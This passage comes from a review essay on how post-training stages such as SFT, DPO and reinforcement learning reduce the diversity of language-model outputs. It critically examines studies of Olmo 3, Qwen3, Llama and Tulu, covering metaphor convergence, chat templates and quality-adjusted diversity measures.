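The changes in diversity also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, Instruct lost 39% during SFT, regained 21% during DPO and lost another 37% during reinforcement learning. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict the output of a piece of code, it lost only 9% during SFT and 63% during DPO. A developer who tested only one of these tasks would misjudge which stage reduces diversity most on the other.

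RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself, because most of these models also improved little. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think. A model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The best counterexample is a version trained longer on code. It solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with fewer than a fifth for the base model. Its answers were still as far apart as the base model's, though its correct answers alone were more alike.

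Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards reduce diversity more, because the RL-Zero version with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity and the one with code rewards kept 88%. Their task-by-task figures support this only weakly. The version with general rewards averages about 85%, although it should have kept a lot if more specific rewards reduce diversity more. The 99% also depends on CRUXEval, where the instruction-following version's answers were twice as varied as the base model's. Without that task, its average is about 93%.

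The base model's outputs are less varied at a temperature of 0.6 than at its recommended temperature of 1.0. Its average embedding distance was 0.323 at 0.6 and 0.368 at its recommended settings. Against that higher baseline, the tuned models would have kept about a third of the diversity or slightly less, so using 0.6 understates the loss.

### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data. Think's SFT examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. After SFT, Think was narrower than Instruct on 13 of the 15 tasks. The paper says all 15, but its own figures show Instruct was narrower on IFEval and WildBench.

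Other work supports this explanation. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on machine-written text from diverse sources kept a broader range of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no inherent tendency for SFT to narrow a model's outputs. It compared how similar a model's outputs are to one another with how similar the texts it is meant to imitate are to one another. Some models start out less varied than those texts and others more varied, and fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to them. This matches the theory that SFT reproduces the spread of its data, and it would explain why Instruct's SFT could widen the outputs of a model that Think's SFT had narrowed.

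But the Olmo comparison can't prove that the number of teachers is what matters, because Think and Instruct also differ in the kind of examples, the use of written reasoning and the starting model for SFT. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from many, then apply identical DPO to both. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data to future work.

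The same problem affects the comparison of DPO. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO reduced Think's diversity only a little because SFT had left little to lose. That explains part of the difference, but DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity (about 37%) than of Think's (11%). DPO may have a stronger effect on a model that still has a wide range, as the researchers propose. But Instruct's preference data were also different, with multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, either of which could have contributed.

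Instruct had more teachers than Think but ended with slightly less variety, keeping 34% of the base model's diversity compared with Think's 38%. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the data determine when a model narrows and how sharply, but not how narrow it finally becomes. Two model lines are not much evidence that diversity falls to a similar level whatever the data, especially as one line descends from the other's SFT model. The result does show that variety restored during SFT can disappear again during DPO, so developers who want to keep it need to monitor the later stages too.

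The later stages restored little of the diversity that Think had lost. Reinforcement learning recovered only 4 points on average, mainly in code and summarisation. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which pass@k deteriorates during SFT and does not recover during reinforcement learning.

### More varied words, more similar stories

Tuning reduced Olmo 3's average Vendi Score from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8, but the wording of its answers often became more varied. The finished Think model had a higher n-gram score than the base model on ten tasks and a lower one on five, four of them in mathematics and code. Anyone who measured diversity by n-grams alone would have concluded that tuning made the model more diverse on most tasks.

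The two kinds of measure differ most on story writing. Think's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories out of 16, and both Think and Instruct produced 2.6. Part of the rise in the n-gram score may come from repetition within the base model's stories. The base model's n-gram score was 0.36 at the recommended temperature, and low temperatures are known to make base models repeat themselves.

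GPT-4.1-mini, which Karouzos and colleagues used as a judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. It preferred Think's stories as often as Instruct's, although Instruct learned partly from OpenAI models and Think learned from other companies' models, so a bias towards OpenAI's style is unlikely to explain the result. The base model's stories may have been repetitive, which would have made them easy to beat. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it. None of the 13 models combined the variety of the base model with the quality of the tuned ones.

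Embedding distance doesn't capture everything a reader would notice in a story. Twelve stories about different characters could all open with the weather and end in reconciliation, and their embeddings might still be far apart. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines two features that embedding distance may miss, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became less varied after tuning, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity.

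Results on questions of opinion are harder to interpret. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance. But its contradiction score, which is above 1 when answers contradict each other more than they agree, only fell from 1.09 to 1.04, while Instruct's fell to 0.95. Think's answers were similar in content overall but still sometimes contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether these contradictions reflect different positions or an inconsistent model, and their measures don't identify the viewpoints that disappeared.

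### Switching off the reasoning

Think might give similar answers because it reasons to the same conclusion each time. If so, answering without reasoning should restore its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the model went straight to its answer. They report that this restored no diversity on any task and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights rather than in the format of its answers.

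For most tasks the figures agree with them. Embedding distance rose from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM, where the base model's was 0.408. On HumanEval it fell by about half. Stories became slightly more varied, as the distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540.

Summaries are a clear exception. The table gives the embedding distance for the finished Think model with and without reasoning, and the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

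| Task | Base distance | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Wins with reasoning | Wins without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

In summaries of Reddit posts, switching off Think's reasoning restored more than four fifths of the lost diversity. The weights had not changed, so the claim that the format has no effect is too strong. But the summaries also became much worse, and some of the regained variety probably comes from summaries that are bad in different ways. The practical advice from Karouzos and colleagues therefore still holds for someone who wants several good summaries: turning off Think's reasoning is not enough to recover useful variety.

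### The Qwen3 comparison

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested a larger model, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B, by sampling ten answers per question from its base and tuned versions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model.

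Liu grouped the answers by shared pairs of neighbouring words, which measures wording rather than meaning. If a base model expressed one idea in ten different ways, its answers could therefore be split into ten groups, which would inflate the gap.

A separate test on 790 questions suggests that this problem is serious. Liu measured how often all of a tuned model's answers to a question fell into one group. This happened on 40% of questions when Liu grouped answers by word pairs and 79% when Liu grouped them by embeddings. Liu regards the word-pair measure as conservative because it understates how often tuned models repeat themselves. But if it misses even more repetition in the base model, it overstates the difference between the base and tuned models.

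Liu also followed a smaller model, Zephyr, through its stages. The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not, the opposite of the pattern in Olmo 3's Think line. But this share counts only complete collapse, so it would stay at zero even if SFT reduced a model's answers from ten groups to three on every question.

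Diversity fell more gradually in Liu's entropy measurements. Average entropy per token fell from 1.175 for the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. These figures correspond to branching factors of about 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2, or roughly 127,000, 38,000 and 2,300 equally likely texts of ten tokens. DPO accounted for most of the drop in entropy, but SFT alone cut the number of texts to less than a third.

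The severity also varied widely between models. The share of questions with a single group was by far the highest for Qwen3-14B, at 28.5%. It was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for a tuned Mistral 7B, and 0.5% for a version of Tulu 3 that had been through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Tulu 3 went through more stages than Zephyr but collapsed less often, so the number of stages is a poor predictor of the loss. Liu attributes the difference to the training recipe, though Tulu 3 and Zephyr also start from different base models.

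All of these models are small by current standards. Karouzos and colleagues used only the smaller Olmo 3 models, and Liu's ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern across five sizes of another model family, OPT, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. Testing that directly would require the versions saved between stages, which the companies behind the most capable assistants generally don't release.

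## Experiments on whether tuning creates the narrowness or reveals it

Comparing versions of a model saved between training stages shows when its answers become more alike, but not where the answers it gives most often come from. Tuning might create the narrowness by training the model to favour a few answers. Or the base model might already favour those answers in certain kinds of text, in which case tuning only reveals a preference that the base model's varied output had hidden.

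A hidden preference sounds odd in a model known for its variety, but some simple arithmetic shows how it could work. A base model continues many kinds of text, and its probability for an answer is an average over them:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(kind of text | prompt) · P(answer | kind of text).

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 90% of text that reads like a helpful assistant's and 10% of all other text. If a prompt leads to assistant-like text one time in ten, the comparison appears in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of answers. Tuning that made every answer assistant-like would raise this to 90% without changing how often the model makes the comparison within either kind of text.

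If tuning creates the narrowness, the answers a tuned model favours should depend on its tuning data, and a base model should stay varied whatever the prompt. If tuning reveals the narrowness, tuned models should favour certain answers even when the tuning data never includes them, unfamiliar answers in the data should be hard to instil, and the right prompt should make a base model nearly as narrow as a tuned one. Both hypotheses predict that an ordinary comparison will find the base model more varied. The gap between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B therefore can't show which is right, although Liu takes it as confirmation that alignment causes the sameness.

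### Favourites missing from the training data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested these predictions directly. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and from Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request, where 1 means the same embedding.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
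|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers are already strikingly similar after SFT and that the later stages add only modestly to this. That fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3, where DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers. The scores should also be compared with a baseline, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from the same collection and found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. The smaller Tulu model scored no higher than that after SFT.

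This test also left out the base models, so Fortier and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples from a small dataset called LIMA, plus 30 requests for metaphors with answers in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the researchers were looking for, so that the model would learn the format without being shown what to put in it.

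The fine-tuned model still repeated certain images. In 100 metaphors per topic, time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, while the metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of its metaphors. The tuning data contained none of these pairings, so the model must have learned them in pretraining, but this doesn't show that the base model produced them as often.

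### Adding a sandwich

Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to the training data, using the exact prompt they would later test. In separate runs, the metaphor used the model's most common image, its second most common, its sixth most common, or a food that had never appeared in its output. One food metaphor compared time to a sandwich "made in the morning and eaten at noon".

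Adding the favourite raised it to between 48% and 92% of the metaphors, depending on the topic. The sixth favourite reached only 1% to 12%, and none of the food images appeared, even though training passed over each example about 14 times. They didn't appear with full fine-tuning either, which adjusts all the model's weights rather than a small set of added ones.

They conclude that tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, but another of their experiments shows that this is too strong. The model began to use the sandwich metaphor once they had put five to seven copies of it in the data, which is well under 1% of the training examples.

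A rough calculation suggests why the number of copies matters. With full fine-tuning, one added example raised the river's share of metaphors about time from 57% to 90%, multiplying its odds by about 6.8. The same multiplier would raise an image from 1% to about 6%. If the sandwich started at an assumed one in 10,000, one copy would raise it to about seven in 10,000, and 100 samples would usually miss it. Five copies, each with the same effect, would raise it to about 59%. The real effect varies by topic, and for nostalgia the added example slightly lowered the favourite's share, from 79% to 75%. But the low starting odds of rare answers could explain the pattern without any special resistance to new ideas.

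The food examples also had an effect that the researchers left out of their conclusion. With full fine-tuning, the cupcake metaphor for nostalgia never appeared, but the photograph metaphor's share fell from 79% to 32%. Across the five topics in the main experiment, the favourite metaphor's share fell from 39% to 32% on average. These are single training runs, so some of the change may be chance. Still, the results give some reason to doubt Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more varied tuning data might not directly help.

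Ordinary tuning sets contain thousands or millions of examples, often written by only a few other models. If those models share a habit, it will appear in the data far more than seven times.

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

In the most direct test, Fortier and colleagues gave three untuned base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and let them continue, then did the same for the other topics. The images varied, from a rubber band to a worm. One of Llama's continuations described nostalgia as "to memory what a kaleidoscope is to vision".

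Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening made the answers much more uniform. The table shows each base model's most common image and its share of 100 metaphors, along with the most common image from the Llama model fine-tuned on the 30 neutral metaphors.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
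| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

On average, each base model gives its most common answer between 41% and 46% of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned Llama, at 39%. So a few polite words can make a base model about as narrow as light fine-tuning does, at least on this task.

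Time is an extreme case, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 metaphor topics on 15 recent models and found that individual models varied least on time. On the other four topics here, the favourite usually accounts for less than half of the metaphors. The contrast with plain completion is also hard to measure exactly, because many plain completions didn't follow the "[topic] is a [image]" form. The program that extracted the images sometimes failed as a result, and Fortier and colleagues counted this messiness as a sign of diversity.

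The table also shows that tuning does more than reveal a fixed favourite. Llama's base model and its fine-tuned version have the same favourites on time and doubt but different ones on the other three topics. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several possible favourites and that the prompt or the tuning data determines which one emerges.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation that fits these results. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to continue text as many different people and characters would. A dialogue format makes a helpful assistant the most likely of these to continue the text, and tuning then refines that character. On this account, "Sure! Happy to help." would narrow a base model's output because it signals that a helpful assistant is writing. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

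But a base model may have learned how an assistant writes from text that assistants produced. The developers of Olmo 3 included instruction data before tuning began, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it had seen more such text. The favourites may therefore come partly from earlier tuned models whose answers ended up in the pretraining data. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots would help separate the influence of those answers from that of the other pretraining text.

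### Counting the plausible next tokens

Yang and colleagues reached a similar view by measuring the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at each step. They sampled 50 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. For short answers, they calculated the entropy at every step from the probabilities of all the tokens that top-p sampling kept. For long answers, they used a substitute that took less computation, the average negative log probability of the chosen tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

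The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 than in the base versions. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely openings and the tuned model about 2.5. We would expect a large gap at the start if tuning mainly selects a kind of text, because the opening words do much to determine what kind of text follows.

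To test this, Yang and colleagues had the Llama 3 70B base model write most of each answer. Whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, they inserted one word from a much smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Most of the inserted words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that tuning steers a model towards predictable paths that the base model already contains.

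Some of this drop may be unrelated to the assistant's style. Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. Replacing the model's own text with random tokens raised the branching factor only temporarily. Inserting equally confident words in a different style would show how much of the drop comes from the assistant's style.

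The branching factor also counts tokens rather than meanings. Two near-synonyms that lead to the same story count as two branches, so a fall from 12 to 1.2 could partly mean that the model has fewer ways to begin the same answer.

Yang and colleagues compared training stages and found that SFT caused the larger drop in one Olmo 2 model (42%, against 21% for DPO), while DPO caused the larger drop in a bigger one (26%, against 15% for SFT). This again suggests that the training recipe affects how much a model narrows, even if the paths it settles on were already in the base model.

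### Taking away the chat format

If tuning ties the narrowness to the assistant's role, a tuned model should give more varied answers when the signs of that role are removed. Chat products wrap each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template, across nine tasks. Answers were more diverse without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories by Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance from 0.19 to 0.38.

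The dialogue structure mattered more than the exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones made the answers only modestly more varied, and keeping just the words "user" and "assistant" in plain text still produced less varied answers than a bare request.

This can be consistent with the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse lies in the weights rather than the format. They removed only the written reasoning, and the model was still replying as an assistant. Tuning could easily have changed the weights so that the model gives narrow answers whenever the assistant's format is present.

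Removing the template also removed some of tuning's benefits. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the usual template, then tested it with and without the template. They also trained a separate copy on plain requests.

| Test | Base model | Template | Same model, plain request | Trained on plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26% | 39% | 24% | 44% |
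| Following instructions (IFEval) | 18% | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26% | 16% | 30% | 13% |
| Story distance (WritingPrompts) | not reported | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Story distance (ROCStory) | not reported | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Without its template, the tuned model scored close to the base model on all three tests of skill. This supports the idea that tuning leaves much of the base model's behaviour intact beneath the assistant's. It also means the extra variety probably includes more bad answers. The copy trained on plain requests gave more encouraging results. It matched or beat the templated version on mathematics and following instructions, and it wrote more varied stories, though the gain in variety was small on one of the two story sets.

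### Choosing among patterns from pretraining

Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, so their metaphor experiments can't show where a favourite came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on mathematical text they had chosen. The text included worked solutions in several recognisable formats, some in code and some in ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers.

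The models converged on one of the pretraining formats, usually within a single pass through the problems. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the less common one almost exclusively. Doubling the amount of the more common format in pretraining gave a similar starting mix, but the model then converged on the more common format and its accuracy fell. The outcome also depended on model size. With the same pretraining data, a model with 150 million parameters converged on code and one with a billion converged on ordinary language.

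Here pretraining supplied the options, but reinforcement learning caused the concentration. The untuned models produced a mixture with ordinary prompts. "Revealing" therefore describes where the favourites come from better than how strongly a tuned model prefers them. Both models are tiny, and the study tracked formats rather than ideas, so the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning may differ in a large assistant.

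### Getting breadth from a base model

The source of the narrowness affects what a base model is useful for. If tuning created all of it, any sensible prompt would get varied answers from a base model. If much of it is already latent in the base model, the answers will be varied only when the prompt doesn't lead the model to respond like an assistant. In that case, a company that offered a base model behind a chat template could lose much of the variety it had kept the model for, and a test that used such a template would underestimate how varied the model's answers can be.

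A prompt can narrow the output even when it contains no assistant. Fortier and colleagues put three example metaphors before a request for a metaphor about time. When the examples were familiar, such as a rollercoaster or a storm, 82% of the results compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional examples, such as a library or a kettle, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the remaining 71% were spread over 26 other images. With a mixed set that included only one familiar example, rivers made up 64%.

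## Studies that count only the good answers

The comparisons so far mostly counted a base model's bad answers along with its useful ones. Much of the variety lost in tuning may therefore be error, irrelevance or noise, which is a serious objection to the idea that tuning trades diversity for quality. In some tasks, even good answers shouldn't vary much. Sumita and colleagues note that translations and summaries should stay faithful to their source, so more variety in meaning isn't always an improvement.

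### Several answers in one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that for open-ended questions, quality control and longer answers explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. They took five answers per question from the base model Llama 2 7B and from its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. They used two question sets. ConflictingQA has 434 questions on controversial topics that can be answered yes or no, and LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. To measure the similarity of two answers, they divided the number of word stems the answers share by the number that occur in either.

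| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Similarity | Length (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| ConflictingQA | Base with example answers in the prompt | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| ConflictingQA | Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| ConflictingQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| LIMA-OE | Llama 2 base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 1 |
| LIMA-OE | Base with example answers in the prompt | 4.34 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
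| LIMA-OE | Llama 2 Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| LIMA-OE | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.90 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

The tuned answers are more alike, but they are also longer and more helpful. Lake and colleagues explain this by aggregation. Suppose five base answers to a question about insomnia each suggest a different remedy, and a tuned answer lists all five. Two such lists will look much alike, but either one gives the reader every remedy in the base answers.

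They describe the change with two terms from a framework by Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers express different views from one sample to the next. It has Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In these terms, tuning replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

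To check whether tuning had lost any useful content, the researchers compared the base model's answers on LIMA-OE with Llama 2 Chat's answers to the same questions. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned answer covered the content of each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that were poorly covered tended to be unhelpful, and the tuned answer usually covered the helpful ones. But the helpfulness rating applies to the whole base answer, not just the part missing from the tuned one. A rambling answer with one excellent and unusual idea would get a low rating, so losing that idea would look harmless.

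GPT-4 sorted the answers on ConflictingQA into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model usually took one side, while Llama 2 Chat usually presented both and did so far more consistently. This helps someone who asks only once, because the base model would have shown them just one side. Still, giving both sides isn't always Overton pluralism. One of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving both sides of that would be a fault.

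Aggregation is also a poor explanation for the similarity of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. On ConflictingQA, they were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but more similar to one another, so a model can give similar answers without putting much into each one. But longer texts on the same topic tend to share more of their words, so the similarity scores probably exaggerate how much variety Llama 2 Chat lost.

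### Recovering tuned answers from a base model

Lake and colleagues also tested whether a prompt alone could make a base model answer like the tuned one. They tried prompts of increasing detail. The simplest, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example questions with answers written by people. Its results are in the table rows for the base model with example answers.

On both question sets, prompting the base model with URIAL produced roughly 70% of the helpfulness gain that Llama 2 Chat showed. On ConflictingQA, it raised similarity only about a third as much as tuning did, and on LIMA-OE a little over half as much. A prompted base model may therefore be a useful middle option, although some of the difference in similarity comes from its shorter answers.

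The more detailed prompts used the tuned model's own answers as examples. The most successful prompt also included a GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question. With that prompt, the base model's answers had a similarity to the tuned model's of 0.33 on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 between two answers from the tuned model. The base model's scores appear to use the closest match among five attempts, which would also raise them.

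Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful, assistant-like part of a base model's behaviour without extending it. The detailed prompts are weak evidence for this, since they contain a summary of the answer, which already settles what to include. The URIAL result is better evidence, but it leaves about 30% of the improvement unexplained. All the base models had at most seven billion parameters, and the questions did not test difficult reasoning.

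### Counting distinct answers above a quality bar

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built the quality requirement into the measure itself. They call the result effective semantic diversity, and it is a form of quality-adjusted diversity. Their first test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and lets the model write any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return identical outputs on all the test inputs, however different their code looks. The score is

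number of distinct valid programs / number of programs sampled,

with 32 programs for each task.

Counting only acceptable answers can reverse a diversity ranking. Suppose two models each answer a question ten times. The base model gives 9 distinct answers, 3 of them acceptable, and the tuned model gives 4 distinct answers, all acceptable. If the score is the number of distinct answers divided by ten, the base model gets 0.9 and the tuned model gets 0.4. If only acceptable answers count, the base model's score falls to 0.3 and the tuned model's stays at 0.4.

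Even so, the tuned model's good answers are more repetitive. If its four distinct answers came up 5, 3, 1 and 1 times, 32 of the 45 possible pairs among its ten acceptable answers would differ, or 71%. The base model's three acceptable answers all differ. The score also doesn't show which good answers each model gives. If the two models share only one acceptable answer, tuning has added three good answers and removed two.

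Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with tuned descendants. They reported each difference as an effect size, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and they describe anything above 0.8 as large. When only valid programs counted, preference-tuned models, including those trained with reinforcement learning, were more diverse than base models, with an effect size of 1.29. They were less diverse on embedding distance, which ignores whether a program works, with an effect size of −2.29. Preference-tuned models also repeated themselves more than SFT models among their valid programs (−1.31), but they produced so many more valid programs that they still came out ahead.

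The number of samples matters too. A base model with many rare but valid answers might keep producing new ones long after a tuned model has run out. Shypula and colleagues used 32 samples throughout and say that further work should check whether some kinds of model run out sooner. The choice also depends on how much work it takes to check the answers. In the ten-answer example, a person would have to read and reject seven of the base model's answers, whereas a program could do it with almost no effort.

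### Better stories that are more alike

For stories, no program can test validity. Shypula and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1. A pair's score is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity).

When the diversity score takes quality into account, two stories of quality 0.5 count a quarter as much as two perfect stories that differ by the same amount. Preference-tuned models beat base models on this measure by an effect size of 1.53, but trailed them by 4.58 when the score ignored quality.

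Their raw scores show where the improvement came from. This table averages the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and the models derived from it over three prompt styles. The maximum score is 100.

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Quality-adjusted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 19 |
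| Meta's own Instruct model | 29 | 51 | 4 |

SFT doubled the base model's quality-adjusted score. DPO then made the stories much better but also much more alike, and the two changes cancelled out. In the paper's statistical comparison, preference tuning has a large advantage over SFT on stories (1.54), but it has none in these averages or in those for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Despite the equal scores, someone who wants one finished story would do better with a later version, while a writer collecting rough ideas might prefer the SFT model.

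Meta's own tuned models scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons, even after the adjustment for quality. It is surprising that a finished assistant would write worse stories than its base model, so the prompts may have suited it poorly. The tuned models' advantage on stories therefore comes largely from the Tulu recipe, and doesn't show that tuning in general increases the supply of good, distinct stories.

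### What Olmo 3 lost among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues used a similar filter in their stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3. On six tasks that a program can grade, they measured the average embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would have stayed the same. The share of the diversity loss that remains among correct answers therefore estimates how much tuning narrowed them.

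They report that this share is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and between 57% and 64% on the three mathematics sets. On code, it is 38% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and under 10% for HumanEval. We can roughly check these figures against their averages for the finished Instruct model. On GSM8K, for example, the distance fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct ones, which gives 65%.

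| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Share from these averages | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
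| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of shares are fairly close except on MBPP, where they are 62% and 38%. These add up to 100%, so Karouzos and colleagues may have reported the share that came from removing errors. Another of their measures supports this reading. They measured how much correct programs differ in structure, as the proportion of parts that two programs don't share. On MBPP this fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it changed little, from 0.59 for the base model to 0.59 for Instruct and 0.53 for Think. Tuning seems to have made correct solutions considerably less varied on MBPP, while the diversity lost on HumanEval came mostly from removing failed programs.

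The HumanEval result is weak evidence, however. The paper lists the base model's success rate as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, and either rate leaves few correct programs to compare. The measure also requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's score comes mainly from problems that are easy for it, while the tuned model's score also includes harder ones.

IFEval checks only explicit requirements such as a word limit, so a dull or false answer can pass. Some of the 83% may therefore be the loss of poor answers that met the requirements.

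These shares also give little indication of how much variety there was to lose. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers came to only 1.7 effective answers, against 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On IFEval the drop was larger, from 3.2 to between 2.1 and 2.3. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuning removes both errors and good alternatives, in proportions that depend on the task. They could not run this analysis on stories or contested questions, where variety matters most, because those have no correct answer for a program to check.

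### Graders with the same taste as raters

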